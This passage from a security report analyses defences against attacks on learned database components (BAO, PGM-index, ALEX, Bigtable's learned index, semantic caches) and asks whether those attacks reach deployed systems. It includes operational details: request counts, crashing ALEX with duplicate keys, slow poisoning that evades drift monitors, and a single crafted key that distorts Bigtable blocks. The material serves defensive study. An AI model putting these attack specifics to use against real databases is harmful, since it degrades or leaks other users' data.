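The guarantee weakens each time the system trains on the same record. In BAO, each query is available for 20 rounds of training. If each round has ε = 0.1, the simplest way of combining the guarantees gives ε = 2, and the limit rises from 52% to 88%. An investigator who runs ten related queries also gets less protection for the whole investigation than for each query.

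Thudi and colleagues recommend drawing a smaller training set at random from a larger one before training starts. In their tests on two standard image collections, this weakened a leading membership attack much more effectively than a stricter ε did. If an optimizer keeps each past query with a probability of one in ten and trains with ε = 1, the model's behaviour can change the odds that a query has run by a factor of at most 0.9 + 0.1 × *e*, or about 1.17. An attacker who started with even odds could become at most 54% confident that the query had run, compared with 73% without the sampling. The sampling discards about 90% of the queries. A busy database might still have enough left to train on, but a quiet one might not.

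The main drawback of differential privacy is lost accuracy. Thudi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was still no feasible way to train neural networks with both a low ε and high accuracy. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, and researchers don't appear to have measured how much accuracy a learned query optimizer or cache would lose.

### Why private training suits a learned index badly

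The usual private training method limits how much each example can change the model in one step, then adds enough noise to hide that change. Du and colleagues explain that this works badly for an index because adding one record shifts the position of every larger key, so it can change every example in a training step instead of one. The noise then has to grow with the number of examples in the step, and the model may learn very little.

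An alternative method adds noise before fitting any lines. It divides the range of keys into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, counts the records in each part, and adds noise to every count. One record affects only about log<sub>2</sub> *N* of these counts, where *N* is the number of distinct keys. The method then estimates each position by adding up at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* noisy counts. The error provably grows in proportion to (log *N*)<sup>1.5</sup>/ε.

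For a million keys, this gives a typical error of roughly 100 positions at ε = 1 and 1,000 at ε = 0.1. A lookup has to fetch at least that many extra records to be fairly sure of including the right ones. The index itself stays small. By Du and colleagues' formulas, 1,000 line segments would need 16 kilobytes, while a private index based on a B+-tree would need about 16 megabytes for a million keys.

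The comparison is mathematical and includes no measured running times. For an encrypted database that would otherwise read every record, fetching a few hundred extra ones is much less work. In an ordinary in-memory database, those extra records could make lookups much slower than in a B-tree. The fetched range also has a small chance of missing a matching record, and the method doesn't yet support updates.

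Differential privacy limits how much one hostile key can change a model, but this limit loosens quickly as the attacker adds more keys. Differential privacy therefore gives little protection against an attacker who supplies a tenth of the data.

### Removing suspicious keys

Many defences against poisoning look for training examples that don't fit the rest. One such method for regression, TRIM, searches for the examples that cause the largest errors and removes them. Kornaropoulos and colleagues argue that it would work badly on a learned index, and the seven-key example shows why. After the attacker adds 12, the best line makes these errors:

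| Key | 2 | 11 | 12 (hostile) | 13 | 19 | 32 | 36 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Error | +0.24 | +0.83 | +0.004 | −0.82 | −0.76 | +0.52 | +0.23 | −0.24 |

The hostile key fits better than any other. A filter that removed the key with the largest error would remove 11, which is legitimate.

A more careful filter could remove each key in turn, renumber the rest and fit a new line. Here it would find the hostile key, 12, but only narrowly, because the mean squared error falls to 0.128 without 12, compared with 0.144 without 13 and 0.147 without 11. With thousands of hostile keys, there would be far too many combinations to try, and every removal changes the positions of the keys above it.

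The most damaging keys are hard to spot because they sit beside legitimate ones or in runs that start there. Sato and colleagues proved this placement for attacks that maximise the mean squared error. Their later work shows that at least one best attack also has this form when the goal is to maximise a line's largest error, the error that matters for the PGM-index. An operator could look for runs of adjacent keys, but order numbers and other legitimate keys often form runs too.

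A database also can't throw away a customer's record because its key looks suspicious. If it ignores the key only while fitting the line, the key still takes up a slot and shifts every larger key. The operator could keep suspicious keys out of the main array by storing them in a small separate B-tree. Some lookups would then have to search both structures, and a filter with many false alarms would move much of the data into the B-tree.

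Kornaropoulos and colleagues also consider replacing straight lines with models that are harder to distort. A line needs only two or four 8-byte numbers, and an index may contain thousands of lines. They expect a more complex model to use enough extra time or memory to substantially reduce, or even eliminate, the index's advantage over a B+-tree.

Researchers tested some defences for learned components in 2025 and 2026, including combined cardinality estimators and filters for semantic caches. Similar tests on learned indexes are hard to find. Jue names two possible defences for indexes, a detector that measures how much each key changes the CDF and a monitor that watches the index's structure, but tests neither.

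### Rate limits and monitoring

A rate limit restricts how many requests an account can make in a given time. Its value depends on how many requests the attack needs. The table uses figures from the attacks described earlier and assumes a strict limit of one request per second:

| Attack | Requests needed | Time at one request per second |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a query is in BAO's training data | 1 | 1 second |
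| Crashing ALEX with copies of one key | 423–692 | 7–12 minutes |
| Recovering a key from MySQL's B-tree by timing insertions | 12,592–15,723 | about 4 hours |
| Detecting the PGM timing gap over a network | about 8.9 million | 103 days |
| Making the PGM-index on YCSB 120 times larger | 20 million | 231 days |

The limit would make the last two attacks impractical for a single account, but an attacker with 100 accounts could finish either within three days. The limit would barely delay the first two attacks. An attacker who inserted one copy of a key per minute would still crash ALEX within 12 hours, because the copies stay in the index until someone deletes them.

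Working slowly also helps an attacker evade a monitor that looks for sudden changes. If the monitor compares each day's keys with the previous day's, an attacker can add 0.1% hostile keys a day and reach 10% in 100 days without causing a sharp change. Comparing the keys with a fixed older copy would reveal the drift, but ordinary business growth also causes drift. Jue's finding that naturally skewed data can resemble an attack suggests that this comparison would raise false alarms.

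Monitoring an index's structure may work better than monitoring its keys. In ALEX's normal workloads, a full array almost never led to a sideways split, while the crash with copies of one key needs a long series of them. A program could stop an insertion after, say, ten splits and report an error, so that the attacker's insertion would fail but the database would keep running. Spreading the insertions over weeks wouldn't help the attacker, because the crash would still require those splits. The check would add only a counter to each insertion, but it would not stop attacks that rely on retraining or timing.

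### Tracking where information flows

Information-flow tracking labels each piece of data, for example with its owner's name, and passes the label on to anything the system computes from it. A rule can then withhold a result from any user who lacks permission for one of its labels.

A learned component quickly ends up with everyone's labels. If two users own the seven keys, the line depends on both users' data and carries both labels. In a PGM-index, the point where each segment ends depends on the keys before it, so the labels build up from left to right. In a neural network, almost every parameter may depend on every training query. A strict rule would then bar all ordinary users from the component.

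To be useful, the tracking would need a rule for when the system may drop a label. Differential privacy could supply one, for example by letting the system share a model's parameters if the total ε stays below 1. The tracking would also have to label running times and memory use. The attacks on BAO and the PGM-index never read a forbidden value, so programs that only follow values from one variable to another would miss both leaks.

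Labels could also record how much the operator trusts each source, so that the model is trained only on trusted data. This would block poisoning by new accounts. But if new customers' keys differ from those of existing customers, the model would predict their positions badly, and the new customers would get slower lookups until the operator trusted them.

It would be simpler to run the tracking during testing, to list whose data reaches each model and whose response times depend on that model. Making this list is the first step of Schuster and colleagues' method. An operator could then use separate models or private training only where the list shows information passing between users who don't trust each other.

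## Could these attacks reach systems in use today?

A few could, but the most damaging attacks mostly target research software. Researchers crashed the ALEX index with a few hundred insertions, but known attacks do much less harm to the PGM-index, the learned index with the best-documented use in a product. Large companies use learning in their query optimizers, but under restrictions that would block much of what worked against BAO, a research optimizer. Semantic caches are more exposed, since researchers have planted wrong answers in caches running on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Alibaba's cloud services.

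### Learned indexes in products and prototypes

Manticore Search is an open-source search engine and database that uses the PGM-index for its secondary indexes, which find records by a field such as price or date. Version 5.0.0 introduced these indexes as a beta feature. It built them by default but used them for searching only if the operator changed a setting. In version 6.0.0 they were on by default for all numeric fields, and according to the current manual they are now on by default for text fields too.

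There is less evidence for Infinity, an open-source database for AI applications. Sato and colleagues write that it filters data using structures based on the PGM-index, and cite the 2024 announcement of version 0.1.0. InfiniFlow's *Releases* page lists a real-time secondary index as new in version 0.1.1 but doesn't specify the data structure it uses.

*Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2020) reports initial results from Google's trial of a learned index in Bigtable, a database that holds petabytes of data. The trial used five servers with 4 gigabytes of memory each and a table of 256 million rows with random whole numbers as keys. The learned index cut the average time to read a row by 36% and raised throughput by 55%, mainly because it was small enough to avoid extra disk reads.

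The paper doesn't report that Google put the index into service. *Twenty years of Bigtable* (Baltieri, Beran and colleagues, 2026) reviews the features Google has added over two decades. Its abstract doesn't mention learned indexes, but an abstract is too short to show whether Bigtable uses them.

Ordinary relational databases, which store data in linked tables, seem further behind. Fuad, Vashisth and colleagues (2026) report that nobody has yet comprehensively integrated a learned index into one. Their system, PostLearn, adds a variant of ALEX called ALEX+ to PostgreSQL. If operators adopted something like it, and if ALEX+ splits its nodes as ALEX does, the attack using copies of one key would become a practical concern.

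### Learned optimizers in production

Tian (2025), of Microsoft, writes in *Query Optimization in the Wild* that the industry "remains hesitant" to deploy learned query optimization. Operators need to explain and debug query plans, and a model trained on old queries may make new ones slower. Training and running the models is also expensive.

Companies have therefore mostly kept their existing optimizers and let a learned part adjust a few settings. Tian compares this to fitting a pacemaker instead of transplanting a heart, and lists several such features:

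| Product | What the feature learns from | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SQL Server | Gaps between estimated and actual row counts when a query repeats | Whether the estimator treats conditions as unrelated, partly related or fully related |
| Microsoft SQL Server | Earlier runs of a repeated query | How much of the query runs in parallel |
| Google BigQuery | Earlier query runs | Some details of joins, and how much runs in parallel |
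| Amazon Redshift | The database's workload | Which query results to store for reuse |

These limits also restrict an attacker, who could use this feature to push SQL Server's estimator towards the wrong one of three assumptions but couldn't make it produce arbitrary estimates the way PACE did with a neural network.

Redshift's feature carries a different risk. Like the forecaster's temporary indexes, a stored result could speed up another user's query and so reveal what a group has been asking for. This could happen only if the user and the group share a database and Redshift uses the stored result for both. This is an inference from the general design, and an experiment would have to confirm it.

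### Would the attack on BAO work at Microsoft?

Microsoft runs QO-Advisor, a system that grew out of BAO but learns in a different way, so *Learned Systems Security* is only partly right to describe BAO as "used in production by Microsoft". Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues (2022) report in *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* that QO-Advisor was on by default for SCOPE, Microsoft's internal system for processing large datasets. SCOPE runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day.

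QO-Advisor works on jobs that recur with the same operations but different data, which make up more than 60% of the total. Once a day, away from the live system, it goes through these steps:

1. A model looks at the day's past jobs and recommends at most one change for each, which turns one of the optimizer's 256 rules on or off.
2. The optimizer plans each job again with the change, and QO-Advisor drops the change if the estimated cost rises.
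3. QO-Advisor runs a small number of the remaining jobs both ways in a test environment.
4. A second model uses the results to reject changes that would probably make jobs slower.
5. The optimizer applies the surviving changes the next time those jobs run.

In the BAO attack, a query that had run once could change the plan that another user got. A one-off query to SCOPE would not do this, because QO-Advisor changes plans only for recurring jobs. An attacker could submit a copy of a colleague's recurring job and check whether it ran unusually fast. Even if SCOPE treated the copy as the same job, a fast run would reveal only that somebody runs the job regularly. Many recurring jobs would run no faster, because QO-Advisor had found no improvement for them. Running times also vary on such a large cluster, so one measurement would be weak evidence.

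Poisoning looks difficult too. Jobs from many teams train the same recommendation model, so one team could in principle influence another's recommendations. But a harmful recommendation would have to pass the cost check and the second model, and it could alter only one rule. The model also learns from estimated costs instead of running times, so slowing the machines wouldn't directly distort its training. An attacker could still try to disturb the test runs.

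Zhang and colleagues added these checks to control costs and avoid slow jobs, not to stop attackers. An attacker would also need access to SCOPE, and so would probably be an employee or someone who has taken over an employee's account.

These protections depend on the current design. Tian describes a proposal to move the optimizer into a separate service shared by several database engines. If that service learned from all their queries, many more users would share one model.

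### Could a user poison an index in Manticore Search?

Suppose a shopping site uses Manticore to filter ten million listings by price. The site would meet two of the conditions for an attack. Sellers choose their own prices, so an untrusted user can insert chosen keys, and all the prices go into one shared index.

The damage would still be small. A seller would have to post a million listings to add hostile keys equal to 10% of the legitimate ones, as in the experiments on the PGM-index. If prices are in whole cents up to $1,000, there are only 100,000 possible values. A straight line can pass through any two points, so an index that predicts the first listing at each price needs at most about 50,000 segments. At the segment sizes Sato and colleagues measured, these would take up less than a megabyte. A field that accepted any 64-bit number would give the attacker many more values to choose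 from.

Timing attacks are an even weaker threat here because the seller sees only web page load times, which vary by far more than the 46 nanoseconds measured in the PGM experiment.

Ferragina and Vinciguerra, who introduced the PGM-index in 2020, claim on its website that its guarantees make it "resistant to adversarial inputs and queries". The claim is reasonable for lookup time in an index that doesn't change, because the worst case grows no faster than a B-tree's. It is less convincing for an index that accepts insertions, because by their own comparison the worst-case lookup time then grows with the square of the B-tree's. The guarantees also didn't prevent the poisoning and timing attacks described earlier.

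### What could one strange key do in Google's design?

Bigtable stores rows in blocks, and reading the wrong block would be slow. Abu-Libdeh and colleagues therefore use a straight line to decide which block each row goes into when the database writes a file. Lookups use the same line, so they always find the right block, and an attacker can't lengthen the search by making predictions worse. But the blocks can differ in size, and an attacker might exploit that.

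Row keys are text, and the index turns them into numbers using the range of characters found at each position. Suppose a file holds ten million rows of 1 kilobyte each, about 32 to a block, with evenly spread eight-digit keys. Each position in a key has ten possible characters. Then a user adds one row with the key "zzzzzzzz". The standard character order has 75 characters from "0" to "z", so the index now allows for 75 at every position. The legitimate keys still use only ten of them, so their numbers form tight clusters separated by wide gaps.

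One row among ten million barely changes the line. But under the published formulas, each group of about 10,000 rows whose keys share their first three digits now falls into one or two blocks, so a lookup might read up to 10 megabytes instead of 32 kilobytes. The strange key would not affect Bigtable's ordinary index, which starts a new block whenever the current one is full.

This is a calculation from the 2020 design, not a tested attack. Google's test keys contained only digits, so the trial wouldn't have revealed the problem. Engineers could fix it by splitting oversized blocks. The other conditions for poisoning would be easy to meet in this design. Bigtable would fit a new line in the background each time it wrote a file, so a user's rows would reach the model automatically. The user would still need an application that let them choose the row key.

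### Shared databases and public maps

Yang and colleagues suggest two ways an attacker could insert keys into a learned index. One is through databases that large companies share among many applications, such as Meta's ZippyDB and Google's Bigtable. They acknowledge that shared databases don't yet use learned indexes. An outsider usually can't write to such a database directly, and would have to go through an application that stores user data under keys the user can choose.

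An attacker could also poison an index through datasets that the public helps to build, such as OpenStreetMap or data collected from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The white-box assumption is fairly realistic for OpenStreetMap, because anyone can download the map and learn the legitimate keys. But poisoning a PGM-index on 200 million longitudes at a rate of 10% would take 20 million false places, which other contributors would probably notice and remove.

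An ALEX index on the same longitudes would be far easier to attack if it accepted repeated keys, since about 450 copies of one longitude were enough to crash it in experiments. Ordinary mapping might also crash it, because some borders follow a line of longitude, and a contributor who traced one in detail would add hundreds of points with the same value. An operator might therefore discover the weakness before any attacker did.

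### Do laboratory attacks overstate the danger?

There are good reasons to think these attacks could reach systems in use today, but Sato and colleagues' attacker knows every legitimate key and adds millions more. The PGM timing experiment ran on a local machine, and the BAO attack used training sets of only 100 queries. *Learned Systems Security* calls for more research on attackers who can only partly control what a model learns from, because such attackers are more realistic and less studied.

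But some attacks need less knowledge. To crash ALEX with copies of one key, an attacker only needs permission to insert repeated keys and a rough idea of the range. Sato and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the legitimate keys could estimate their distribution from limited observations.

Yang and colleagues argue that white-box experiments give an upper bound on what a black-box attacker could do. This is true only if the white-box attack is the best possible, and only for the weakness it targets. Their white-box attack on ALEX's spare slots raised memory use by at most a third, while their black-box attack on its pointers used up all the memory. A calculated limit, like the one Sato and colleagues derived for the PGM-index, is more reliable than one inferred from experiments.

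White-box results are useful even to an operator who doesn't expect an attack. Sato and colleagues propose using their hostile keys as a stress test, because the keys show how badly an index could perform if ordinary data grew in an unfavourable way.

### Would anyone notice a real attack?

The evidence for attacks on learned indexes and optimizers comes from experiments in which researchers attacked their own copies of the software. A real attack could easily pass for an ordinary fault. An attack that makes an index fill a server's memory looks like a software bug, and a cardinality estimator made inaccurate by an attack looks like one that needs retraining. An attacker who times a query to find out whether it has run before leaves only a valid query in the logs.

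The cause of a slowdown can be hard to find even when nobody is attacking. Before QO-Advisor, a Microsoft team tried a method that changed many optimizer rules at once. Zhang and colleagues report that when a job then became unexpectedly slow, debugging was "almost impossible". Changing one rule at a time lets engineers see which change caused the problem and undo it. If an attacker caused the slowdown, an operator who can't trace it may restart the server or retrain the model without ever learning of the attack.
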